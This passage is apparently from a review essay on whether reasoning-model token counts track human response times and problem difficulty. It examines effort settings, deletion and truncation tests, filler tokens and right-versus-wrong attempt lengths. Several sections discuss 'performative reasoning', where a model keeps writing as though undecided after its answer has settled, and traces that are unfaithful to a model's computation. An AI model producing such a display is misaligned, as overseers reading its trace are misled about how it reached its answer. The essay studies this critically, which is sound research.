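The pattern did not hold on hard questions. R1-Distill averaged 7,387 tokens on competition questions that only it failed and 6,500 on those that both models failed, which were presumably harder. Su and colleagues call this drop underthinking. DeepScaler did the reverse, averaging 5,240 tokens on the questions that only it failed and 5,846 on the shared failures. Traces were capped at 8,000 tokens, and R1-Distill's averages suggest that many of its traces reached that limit. A trace that hits the cap is both long and wrong, so token counts on the hardest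 questions partly reflect the cap.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, avoided some of this by using puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each size of this and three other puzzles, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the models whose traces they could read.

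As the puzzles grew, reasoning models wrote more and their accuracy slowly fell. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed to almost zero, they began to write less, even though most traces were well below the length limit. The decline was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because length rose and then fell with difficulty, a researcher couldn't tell from a trace of moderate length whether the puzzle was moderately hard or almost impossible for the model.

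Shojaee and colleagues treat the decline as a failure of reasoning models, but the token-price calculation also predicts it for problems past the turning point, where writing less saves tokens and barely lowers the chance of success. This may explain the decline on the largest puzzles. With 15 disks, the solver would have to list 32,767 moves, which don't fit into 64,000 tokens. The same explanation doesn't work for smaller puzzles. Claude's attempted solutions were already almost always wrong at eight disks, which take only 255 moves.

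Compound problems are a third case in which trace length doesn't match difficulty. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 one question that required squaring and another that required summing and then squaring. The model wrote about 300 more tokens on the squaring question, even though squaring was only one part of the other task, and was 12.5% less accurate on it. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports the drop in accuracy for the compound task, but the paper reports it for the simpler one. This is a single example, though Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question.

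They also ran a systematic test on ten models, and its results were less strange. In one part, each of 40 questions had 30 versions, in which the model had to apply the same operation once, twice and so on up to thirty times. Most models wrote more as the number of steps rose. The exception was the smallest, R1-Distill with 1.5 billion parameters, which wrote less on the harder language questions. In the other part, the researchers joined 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and checked whether

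tokens for both problems together ≈ tokens for the first + tokens for the second.

Every model failed this test by a wide margin. The test applies Donders's assumption of additivity to tokens instead of seconds, and people don't always satisfy that assumption either. Zhang and colleagues compare the models with an ideal, not with people's measured times, so the failure doesn't show that models satisfy it less well than people do. But it does mean that half the tokens spent on a compound problem can't be taken as the number each half needs.

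They then fine-tuned models on compound-problem answers whose length was close to the sum of the parts. According to The Decoder, the deviation fell by 40.5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose on all six benchmarks. A modest amount of further training could therefore change the relation between a problem's structure and the length of its trace.

### The dispute over learned verbosity

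The evidence from training bears on a published objection to de Varda's team. Vankov and colleagues suspect that trace length reflects learned templates for how much to write. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports that they found GPT-OSS-120B wrote long traces for trivial questions such as 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting had negligible effects on accuracy in five of six tasks. If tokens played the same role as effort in people, asking for more of them should have improved the answers.

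De Varda's team replied that traces are connected to accuracy and that their length follows known dimensions of difficulty. The long trace for 2 + 2 could reflect a minimum length, since a model that always writes some introductory text will write too much on the easiest sums and still write more on harder ones. The team defends the match with people at what psychologists call the rational level, which concerns how a system should use its resources given its goals. It does not claim that people and models go through the same steps.

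In May 2026, Hu and Wang tested whether two GPT-OSS models wrote longer traces on harder arithmetic problems at low, medium and high effort. They used four contrasts: subtraction against addition, a carry against none, three numbers against two, and two digits against one. Across two notations, both models and all three effort settings, the models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

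This is less evidence than it seems, because the three effort settings hardly differed on the sums, with a ratio of tokens at high effort to tokens at low effort of about 1.0. The 48 comparisons are therefore closer to 16 comparisons made three times. Half of those 16 involve sums with more numbers or more digits, where a model could write more just because it has more to copy out. In the other eight, on operation and carry, the sums are about equally long. All eight go in the same direction as in humans at every setting. If each had an even chance of doing so, all eight would do so one time in 256, but the two models are related and worked on the same sums, so the evidence is weaker than that.

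The carry contrast is the most informative of the four. GPT-OSS-120B reliably wrote more when a sum in digits needed a carry, at all three settings, but the difference was not significant for the two models together (*p* ≈ 0.08). As with people, the effect was not reliable when the sums were in words.

Hu and Wang also tested whether the effort setting changes the correlation between token counts and human times. The average correlation was almost the same at all three settings. They compared the settings in pairs using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, and got 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. A value of 0.42 means the data are about 2.4 times as probable if the setting makes no difference, which would move someone from even odds to a probability of about 70% that it makes none. By convention, a Bayes factor has to be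 below a third to count as even moderate evidence of no difference, so these results are inconclusive, as Hu and Wang say.

The setting's weak effect on trace length is a more serious problem than the size of the Bayes factors. Hu and Wang write that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length of traces. It did fail for arithmetic, and it made only small changes for the other tasks. If trace lengths barely change, their correlation with human times will barely change either, whatever determines those lengths, so the result can't show that the match is robust. Likewise, if the setting hardly changed the number of tokens in Vankov's experiment, the unchanged accuracy there doesn't show that tokens are useless.

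Hu and Wang have an answer to one version of Vankov's argument, since a model that wrote a standard amount of text for every sum would not write more when there is a carry. They don't have an answer to the version in which the templates depend on the problem, because a model could have learned in training to write an extra line whenever it meets a carry. They conclude that the model's policy for how many tokens to use took shape in training and that the effort setting only caps the number, which is close to what Vankov suspected. The two sides now differ mostly over whether to call this policy a habit of verbosity, as Vankov does, or a compiled representation of difficulty, as Hu and Wang do.

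These experiments support reading a token count as a sign of demand, at least for arithmetic. They leave open whether it reflects allocation during the run, since a model could adjust the length of its trace as it goes, for example by checking a doubtful step, without ever responding to the effort setting.

### Do effort settings lengthen traces in other models?

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 descriptions of lines of 4 to 1,024 people, with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Each puzzle had an original version and an equivalent one in which some statements were worded the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy").

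From low to high effort, the average number of reasoning tokens doubled, from 1,014 to 2,052 for the original versions and from 1,545 to 3,455 for the equivalent ones. Accuracy on the original versions rose from 97.7% to 99.9%, and it was only 77.1% with no reasoning at all. In a separate set with 2,048 people, the setting had a much larger effect:

| Effort setting | Tokens, original | Accuracy, original | Tokens, equivalent | Accuracy, equivalent |
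|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,623 | 64.5% | 910 | 53.0% |
| Medium | 10,230 | 85.0% | 7,412 | 61.5% |
| High | 15,130 | 94.0% | 16,641 | 65.0% |

So "ceiling, not dial" doesn't describe reasoning models in general, and it may not describe GPT-OSS in general either. The deep-thinking study ran GPT-OSS-120B on competition mathematics and found that accuracy improved at higher effort settings. The sums and syllogisms that Hu and Wang used are easy for these models, and asking for more reasoning may make little difference when the model reaches the answer in a few lines. A fair test of whether the match with human times survives a change of effort would need problems on which the setting changes the traces.

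The table also shows a reversal like the one in the token-price example. The equivalent versions were harder for GPT-5.4 at every setting, but compared with the originals, it used about a quarter as many tokens on them at low effort and 10% more at high effort. OpenAI hasn't published how the setting works, but this is what one would expect if low effort acted like a high price per token. Accuracy of 53% on a yes-or-no question is hardly better than guessing, so at low effort the model may have stopped reasoning early on the harder versions. A researcher who ranked the two versions by token count would conclude that the originals were harder at low effort and easier at high effort.

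## Does all the text in a reasoning trace do work?

Some of the text in a reasoning trace has no effect on the answer, but a token count still includes it. Asked for 47 + 38, a model might write "7 + 8 is 15, so carry the 1", reach 85, and then redo the sum to check it. The answer probably depends on the line about the carry, but the check has no effect if the model would have answered 85 without it.

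Text can also help without its meaning mattering, because later tokens can use the results of each token's forward pass. In principle, a model could use a row of dots to work out the carry without writing it down.

Idle tokens take as much computing as useful ones, so they don't affect token counts as a measure of computing used. They can distort token counts as a measure of how much a problem demands, if the share of idle text differs between problems. If 40% of every trace were idle, token counts would correlate with human response times just as well as without the idle text.

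### Deleting one sentence at a time

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on a sentence by deleting the sentence and asking again. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) applies this test to 16 models on up to six tasks, including classifying film reviews as positive or negative, school mathematics and medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty told the models to think step by step. They then split each reply into sentences and repeated the question, leaving out one sentence each time. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity".

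OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks. Kimi K2.5 had about 1% on the mathematics problems, even though it solved 96% of them with reasoning and 2% without. GPT-5.4 had 0.1% on the film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty call the first pattern genuine reasoning, the second scaffolding (the reasoning helps but no particular step matters) and the third decoration.

Low necessity doesn't show that the sentences don't contribute to the answer, however, because a trace can contain the same information twice. Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 in columns and then checks the result by working out 50 + 38 − 3. If someone deletes either a line of the column addition or the check, the model can still get 85 from the other calculation. Every sentence then has a necessity of zero, though the model might fail if all of them were deleted. Kimi's results on mathematics seem to fit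 this pattern.

Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the objection. If a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, they argue, deleting one step can disrupt at most one of them, so

necessity ≤ 1/*k*.

They conclude that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a film review, which is absurd. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and two would be enough, because with two complete routes no single deletion changes the answer. The review is also still in the model's input when it answers again, and the model hardly needs its earlier reasoning to recognize "very, very slow" as a complaint.

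The high figures for o4-mini have a different problem: the researchers' software most likely often found no readable answer in the model's reply and counted that as a change. On the film reviews, 88% of deletions changed o4-mini's answer, and a single sentence shown on its own recovered the original answer only 1.6% of the time. A model guessing at random between the two possible answers would match its earlier answer about half the time. The same fault may have lowered Kimi's accuracy when it had to answer directly, which was between 0% and 3% on the film reviews, far below chance. Basu and Chakraborty take that low accuracy as a sign that Kimi can't function without reasoning.

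Errors in extracting a model's answers can greatly distort the results of this kind of test. When Basu and Chakraborty corrected their extraction of Claude Opus's answers on a news-classification task, the measured necessity of its sentences fell from 73% to 3.5%. Because OpenAI hides o4-mini's reasoning trace, they deleted sentences from its visible reply, not from the reasoning tokens that researchers compare with human response times.

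They also conclude that steps matter because of reinforcement learning. But two of their three main examples are models that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, had a necessity of 0.3% on the film reviews.

### Cutting the trace short

When steps repeat each other, cutting off a whole stretch of the trace is a better test. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models and the two GPT-OSS models write full traces for multiple-choice questions. They then cut each trace off at every tenth of its length and made the model answer immediately from what remained.

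Accuracy rose as the models saw more of their traces. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the models got 31% to 42% right with no trace and 49% to 73% with all of it. To separate the effect of content from that of length, Ballon and colleagues also replaced the trace with other text containing exactly as many tokens:

| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy compared with no trace (percentage points) |
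|---|---|
| The model's own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The ranges cover the five models and two sets of questions. Most of the gain depends on the trace having content relevant to the question, in the right order. Shuffled tokens keep some of the gain, presumably because they can still contain hints or even the answer.

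The text in a trace can also do harm. Ballon and colleagues took questions that a weaker model got wrong from a partial trace and gave the same partial traces to stronger models. On GPQA Diamond, with the first 80% of the trace, the stronger models were right only 16% to 25% of the time when they had to answer at once, and 26% to 50% of the time when they could continue reasoning first. They were evidently using the text, since the wrong reasoning often led them to the wrong answer.

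Truncation has weaknesses too. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. This could be because the decisive steps come late, or because a trace often states its conclusion near the end and a model that has to answer at once can copy it. Forced answers also produce artefacts. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply between 90% and 100% of the trace because 27% of its traces ended up including a formatting command that pushed the model towards answering "A".

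Ballon and colleagues also found that between 7% and 11% of the GPQA Diamond questions were answered correctly with no trace but incorrectly with the full trace. Researchers therefore can't assume that the extra text in a long trace brought the model closer to the answer.

### Forward passes without content

The idea that a model could use meaningless text comes from experiments in 2024. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found that filler tokens such as dots can help a model on some algorithmic tasks. Wang and Reid (2026) review this work in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* and note that a model needs detailed supervision in training before it can use the filler. Goyal and colleagues found that special "pause" tokens help models whose pretraining included them.

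Newer models don't seem to benefit from arbitrary extra text, at least in the tests so far. The random tokens in Ballon's experiment gave Qwen3 and GPT-OSS as many extra positions to compute in as the real trace did, but accuracy stayed within about four points of where it started. Wang and Reid replaced part of a reasoning trace with non-reasoning filler of the same length and found that the filler recovered none of the longer trace's benefit.

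Both results concern open models of modest size, and random tokens are a harsh test because a model may have to use some of its computation to ignore them. Dots might give better results. Repeating the question might give better results still, but an improvement would be hard to interpret. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the first words of a question before it has seen the last ones. When the question is repeated, the model can use the whole question to process each word of the second copy. The improvement could come from this better reading rather than from the added passes themselves.

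Some models do all their intermediate work without text, feeding their internal numbers straight back in as the next input instead of converting them into words. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, cite early evidence that this can improve accuracy. They argue that developers have no reason to restrict intermediate steps to readable language if only the answer matters. A token count would miss this intermediate work, as it does in looped models.

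### What extra tokens add to the same argument

Wang and Reid tested whether length helps when the reasoning stays the same. They sampled 25 models many times on the same mathematics questions and paired a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Another language model judged whether the plans matched after the numbers in the traces were blanked out. The model under test wrote both traces, so neither contained text it would not normally produce.

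Traces with 50% more text made almost no difference to the accuracy of most reasoning models. For 13 independently trained models, accuracy was on average 0.5 percentage points lower with the longer traces, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 points lower to no difference. Five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.9 points from the longer traces.

They then labelled the extra text in the longer traces by its function. Elaborating and restating never distinguished pairs where the longer trace won from pairs where it lost. Checking a result did, in the R1-distilled models and to some extent in the others. This fits the arithmetic example, where checking can fix a wrong sum but saying the same thing at greater length can't.

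Comparing only traces that follow the same plan leaves out the extra text that might help most, because a model that abandons a bad approach and starts again has changed its plan. The result is therefore about wordiness and doesn't show that long traces are useless. It also depends on who judges whether two traces share a plan. For models without reasoning training, the longer traces were 0.4 points more accurate in one judge's pairs and 2.4 points less accurate in another's.

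In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote traces in concise and verbose versions with the same calculations, and used two methods to check that the versions matched. The verbose version helped under at least one method in 25 of 32 combinations of model and test, but typically by only 1 to 4 points. The rewrites were unnatural for the models. In a pilot with speculative decoding, the model rejected the first token of all 335 verbose rewrites.

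### When the answer settles before the text ends

A model may also settle on an answer and keep writing as though it were undecided. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* calls this performative reasoning. The company trained probes to read a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through the trace. On easy items, the probes could often read the answer early, while the model was still writing out its deliberation. Stopping the trace once the probe had found the answer saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

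Idle text like this can distort comparisons between problems. Suppose a model writes 600 tokens on an easy problem and settles on its answer after 150, then writes 1,200 on a hard problem and settles after 1,000. The hard problem took twice as many tokens in total, but nearly seven times as many before the answer settled. The total token count ranks the problems correctly but greatly understates the difference between them.

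A model may still be working on a question when a probe can already read its answer. The probe might be picking up a likely first guess, which later text usually confirms and occasionally overturns. If a check catches an error on one problem in fifty, removing it would lower average accuracy only slightly, but the check would still have served a purpose. Similarly, a person who gets a sum of 85 almost immediately may add the numbers again before answering, and the response time includes the second addition.

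Researchers can also test the same text by suppressing it. They lower the probability of words such as "wait", which often introduce a second look at a result, and see whether accuracy holds up. If it does, the model could manage without the second looks those words introduce. But it might still check its work after a different word, or write more elsewhere to compensate, so the number of tokens saved is not an exact measure of how much text was unnecessary.

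### Mazes unlike the ones in training

Reasoning traces are hard to evaluate partly because nobody knows how much reasoning a question needs. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on a task where they could calculate that amount, finding a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained it on the recorded steps of A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising squares first, and measured a maze's difficulty by the number of steps A* needs.

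Researchers trained a model with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, all generated with Wilson's algorithm, to write out the steps of A* search and then the path. It solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, and its traces were longer when A* needed more steps. On mazes generated by the method used in an earlier project, Searchformer, trace length no longer followed the number of A* steps. On 100 grids without walls, the model found a valid path in only five, and some of its traces ran to the 32,000-token limit without reaching one.

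Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computing it needs. They show the relations in scatter plots without giving correlations, so it is hard to judge how strong the relations are. An empty grid is also not necessarily easy for A*. Every square in the rectangle between the start and the goal lies on some shortest path, so A* may examine a few or nearly all of these squares, depending on how it breaks ties.

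The result is less damaging to the demand reading than it first appears, because that reading concerns difficulty *for the model*. Empty grids are hard for a model that fails on 95 out of 100 of them, even if they are easy for a person or a search program. The experiment undermines the inference from the length of the model's trace to the problem's difficulty for anyone else.

Comparisons with human response times rely on that step. Sums and syllogisms are common in training text, so most of those comparisons may be like the familiar mazes, where length tracked difficulty. The invented words that Chen and colleagues used are probably the least familiar material in any of the human comparisons, and the relation almost disappeared with them. But a small model that learned to imitate one search method is very different from DeepSeek-R1, so large reasoning models need to be tested directly for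 the same effect.

In related experiments, Kambhampati and colleagues trained models on mazes, pairing each maze with the trace of search steps for a different one. These models solved new mazes at least as well as models trained on correct traces. Performance fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. If the swapping was random, the length of such a model's trace would carry no information about the maze it was solving, even though its answers were often right.

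This seems to contradict Ballon's finding that a trace for another question usually hurts, but the models were trained differently. Ballon's models had learned from traces that were mostly about the question, so they could learn to rely on the content, whereas the maze models had learned that the content was irrelevant. Whether a model uses the meaning of its trace therefore depends on its training and can't be determined from its accuracy.

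### Hu's letter and the reply

A letter to the journal that published the study by de Varda's team extended the dispute over whether traces do any work to the comparison with people. In its title, Hu asks whether thinking traces are "cognitive cost or performative scaffolding". *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* summarises Hu's worry as being that the text may set up later text without faithfully representing the computation that produces the answer. The letter's author is probably the Yueqing Hu who later wrote that paper with Wang, so the summary may be Hu's own. De Varda had told MIT that the tokens keep "some track of the internal computation".

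De Varda's team gives its answer in the title of its reply, *Reasoning traces need not be faithful to account for the cost of human thinking*. People who think aloud while solving a problem don't give a transparent account of their thinking either. The text could be a poor description of how the model reached 85 and still be longer for the sums that take people longer, just as a person's pupils widen during hard arithmetic without describing it.

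The answer rebuts the objection that traces misdescribe the model's processing, but it would not help against evidence that trace length is unrelated to difficulty, such as the results on unfamiliar mazes, because the team's claim depends on length.

Jessica (2026) describes a broader version of this argument in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a post on a statistics blog. Some people argue that because humans can't fully report their own reasoning, it is unfair to demand complete faithfulness from a model before applying words such as "reasoning" to it. The reply to Hu needs only a weaker claim, because it only has to defend a prediction about length.

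A person's account of their thinking is measured separately from their response time, so an error in the account doesn't affect the timing. With a model, however, the trace is both the account and the source of the token count. If a third of the trace is a display of deliberation after the answer has settled, the token count is too high by that amount, and researchers have no separate measure to check it against. Timing the model wouldn't help, because on a controlled machine the time mostly depends on the token count.

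"Faithful" also has more than one meaning in this debate. Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the trace mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that leaves out the hint may only be incomplete, since any short text has to compress what the network does. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. They also found that models mention hints more often when they have more room to write. A trace can omit an influence and still do useful work, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the trace's length is meaningful.

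Hu and Wang argue that their arithmetic results limit how performative the traces can be. If the text were pure scaffolding, they write, its length should follow a problem's structure only loosely, or only through crude cues such as the length of the question. The carry effect in GPT-OSS-120B is more specific than that. But the objection to their answer to Vankov applies here too, since the model could have learned to add a line for each carry whether or not the answer depends on it. They also claim, based on two models, that the match with people improves with model size.

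The reply to Hu successfully defends the demand reading. A trace can be longer because a problem is harder for the model, even if much of the text is inaccurate or redundant, as long as the amount of idle text doesn't vary in a way that hides the difference. The spending reading never needed this defense. The reply doesn't support the allocation or effort readings, because a match with human response times isn't evidence for either.

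## Does a longer trace mean the same thing when the problem is held fixed?

People and reasoning models both tend to spend longer on harder problems. But among attempts at the same problem, the long ones can be mostly right for people and mostly wrong for models. A correlation across problems can't detect this difference because it averages right and wrong attempts at each problem together.

In a made-up example, ten people and ten runs of a model each attempt an easy problem and a hard one. In each group, eight succeed on the easy problem and three on the hard one.

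| | Easy: right (8) | Easy: wrong (2) | Easy: average | Hard: right (3) | Hard: wrong (7) | Hard: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (seconds) | 10 | 8 | 9.6 | 40 | 25 | 29.5 |
| Model (tokens) | 400 | 700 | 460 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 |

People's average response time and the model's average trace length both rise with difficulty, so comparing only the averages would show agreement. But on either problem, people who took longer were more likely to be right, while longer traces were more likely to be wrong.

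Ignoring which problem an attempt belongs to reverses the comparison. People's right attempts take longer than their wrong ones on each problem, but over both problems the right attempts average 18.2 seconds and the wrong ones 21.2. This is because seven of the nine wrong attempts were at the hard problem, which takes everybody longer.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Researchers remove this effect with item fixed effects, which in effect subtract a problem's average from each attempt at it to show whether right attempts lie above or below that average. For the people in the table, this method estimates that a right attempt takes 9.4 seconds longer than a wrong one. The estimate is a weighted average of the differences on the two problems (2 and 15 seconds), with more weight on the problem where right and wrong attempts are more evenly split. A problem that everybody solves has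 no wrong attempts to compare, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

Wang applied this method to the human and model data that de Varda's team had released. He distinguishes difficulty registration, which is sensitivity to differences in difficulty between problems, from deliberation allocation, which is how a person or model distributes further work after meeting difficulty. The across-item correlations measure registration. Wang's "allocation" is a pattern in behaviour, so it is a weaker claim than the allocation reading of a token count, in which the model decides to use more tokens.

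The basic equation is

log(duration) = baseline of the problem + baseline of the solver + *β* × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + noise,

where duration is seconds for people and tokens for models. A positive *β* means that right attempts are longer than wrong ones at the same problem. Because the equation uses logarithms, a *β* of 0.24 means 27% longer, whatever the units.

Wang used three tasks. H-ARC has 400 ARC grid puzzles with 4,091 human attempts. INTUIT has 144 short questions that call for physical and social intuition. The relational task, called Cortes, asks for yes-or-no judgements about relations. He left out arithmetic because the reasoning models got every sum right. The six reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, the two GPT-OSS models, two Qwen models and GLM-4.5-Air.

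| Task | People: *β* | Models: *β* | Difference between the two | Difference when fitted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (H-ARC) | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.51 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning (INTUIT) | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning (Cortes) | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.97 |

On the grid puzzles, correct human attempts lasted 27% longer than incorrect ones at the same puzzle, while correct model traces were 24% shorter than incorrect ones. The models' token counts still correlated positively with human times across puzzles, at 0.16 to 0.30 for the five models with enough data. The invented table is therefore a fair picture of this task. Before Wang held the puzzle fixed, people's correct and incorrect attempts lasted almost equally long. People took longer when they succeeded at a given puzzle, but they also took longer on puzzles that people often fail, and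 the two effects largely cancelled out.

The effects for intuitive reasoning have the same signs, but the human effect is weak (*p* = 0.087). In relational reasoning, correct attempts were longer for both people and models, so the opposite pattern doesn't hold for every kind of reasoning.

Wang's claim that people and models differ on all three tasks relies on the last column, which comes from a regression fitted to both groups together. That regression is hard to trust for relational reasoning. It gives each problem a single baseline for both groups, and human attempts outnumber model traces by about 39 to 1, so the baseline mostly reflects the human data. If difficulty lengthens traces proportionally more than human response times, as it did in Davidson's experiment, traces on hard problems will lie above that baseline. Wrong answers are concentrated on hard problems, so the estimated effect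 of being wrong would partly be an effect of difficulty. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task. On the grid puzzles, the separate fits for people and models already differ clearly, so the conclusion there doesn't depend on the joint regression.

### One trace per model and problem

The released data contain one trace for each model on each problem, so Wang's *β* for models compares the models that solved a puzzle with those that failed it, not one model's good and bad attempts at the same puzzle.

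The same problem can be harder for one model than for another. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B solves a puzzle in 3,000 tokens and QwQ-32B fails it after 12,000. Giving each model its own baseline removes the part of the gap that comes from QwQ's general wordiness. The remaining gap may only mean that this puzzle is harder for QwQ, in which case the demand reading predicts a longer trace on the failed puzzle. The models also failed most of the grid puzzles, with QwQ-32B wrong on 380 of 400, so the comparison depends on the minority that at least one model solved.

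The human data have a similar gap because they don't identify participants. The +0.24 may therefore reflect differences between careful and careless people more than any one person's choices about when to stop.

Other researchers have collected the repeated attempts that Wang lacked. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, ran four open reasoning models 20 times on each question. On 90 problems from mathematics competitions, an updated DeepSeek-R1 got 83.3% right if they took the shortest of its traces for each problem, 78.2% with a random one and 58.9% with the longest. Both patterns of the invented table appear when they divide the problems into thirds by how often the model solved them:

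| Updated DeepSeek-R1 | Average tokens, right | Average tokens, wrong | Average tokens, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 13,000 | (no wrong answers) | 13,000 |
| Middle third | 15,300 | 20,900 | 15,500 |
| Hardest third | 23,000 | 31,700 | 28,400 |

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) used question fixed effects, as Wang did, but with 16 traces from each of ten models on every question (*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*). For most models, shorter traces were more often right in both mathematics and science, and the relation was stronger on harder mathematics questions. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports that, for two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrong traces were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than right ones on the same problem.

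Wang's finding that a model's longer traces are more often wrong also holds when one model attempts the same problem repeatedly, at least in mathematics. The pattern is less consistent in science. On the hardest third of the GPQA Diamond questions, Hassid and colleagues found that correct and incorrect traces were about equally long, with correct ones slightly longer for three of the four models. Those questions have four options, so many of the correct answers may be lucky guesses after failed reasoning.

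A single slope can also miss a curved relationship between length and accuracy. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled answers from Qwen3 models and found that length made little difference except on questions that a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the right answers and fell for shorter and longer answers. The location of the peak is partly a result of measuring each answer's length as a distance from the average right answer, but that choice doesn't explain the lack of any strong relation on the hardest questions.

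### Do people give up while models run on?

The current version of Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* describes the human pattern as consistent with "selective persistence", in which people fail some puzzles quickly and others after long work. This is more cautious than the title, which suggests that people abandon puzzles they don't expect to solve while models keep going.

People's recorded actions on the grid puzzles support this. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the answer grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. When Wang added the number of edits to his regression, the human *β* fell from 0.24 to 0.13.

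That drop also suggests a more mundane explanation for part of the effect. A person who has worked out the rule still has to build the answer grid, while someone who gives up can skip most of that. In Sigman and Dehaene's three stages, some of the extra time on successful attempts would be spent responding rather than deciding. The token count of a reasoning trace doesn't include a response stage, so people and models could differ even if they thought for equally long.

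In Wang's analysis of model traces, wrong traces on the grid puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than correct traces of equal length, about 0.43 more per 1,000 characters. In relational reasoning, wrong traces repeated more of their own phrases. This fits the idea that models write more when they are unsure, but the repetition also suggests loops. The released traces came from nominally greedy decoding, which made GPT-OSS-20B repeat itself at length in Arthur's study. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, also wrote more on relational problems that it got wrong, so reasoning training can't fully explain the extra length.

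Token caps cut off long traces before they reach an answer, which probably widens the accuracy gap between shorter and longer traces but doesn't create it. Su and colleagues name the token limit as one reason the longest attempts fail, along with late errors. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers close to a limit of 32,000 tokens are almost always wrong, but that longer answers were also wrong more often when they finished well before the limit. That comparison mixes easy and hard problems. Hassid and colleagues give better evidence, since they excluded unfinished traces and still found the gap on the same questions.

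Parsing failures are harder to rule out in Wang's data. His software could read a final grid in only 119 of GPT-OSS-20B's 400 answers to the grid puzzles and could score only 298 of DeepSeek-R1's. The true gap is larger than the measured one if most of the missing answers were long failures cut off at the length limit, and smaller if they were long traces that reached the right answer but gave it in a format the software couldn't read. For this reason, Wang treats the GPT-OSS-20B result as descriptive. The four models with at least 298 scored puzzles all differ from people in the same direction.

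Training could also produce the pattern directly. GRPO's division by length makes wrong attempts longer over time, as Liu and colleagues showed, whether or not the model is unsure. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found a stronger link between length and error in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained on example answers, as one would expect if the algorithm were partly responsible.

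Feng and colleagues found that an abandoned approach can hurt a model's later reasoning in the same run. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark the approaches that a trace tried and abandoned, then deleted one from traces that had ended in a wrong answer and let the model continue from there. For DeepSeek-R1, removing the first abandoned approach raised the share of correct continuations from 20.9% to 29.4%, and removing the last raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. GPT-OSS-120B improved by about as much. Replacing the approach with a short summary helped less than deleting it. A failed attempt therefore lengthens the trace and makes success less likely, partly because the failed text stays in the model's context. This can explain why such traces are long without assuming that the model prefers to persist.

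### Predictors that only recognize the problem

When researchers try to predict whether an attempt will succeed, differences between problems can also be mistaken for information about the attempt. Several studies have trained probes on a model's internal numbers to predict, while it is still writing, whether its answer will be right. Published probes reach an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

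Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested how well one could predict whether an attempt was correct without looking at the attempt. He scored 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 answers to 91,573 problems by whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt. This crude estimate of difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range of the published probes.

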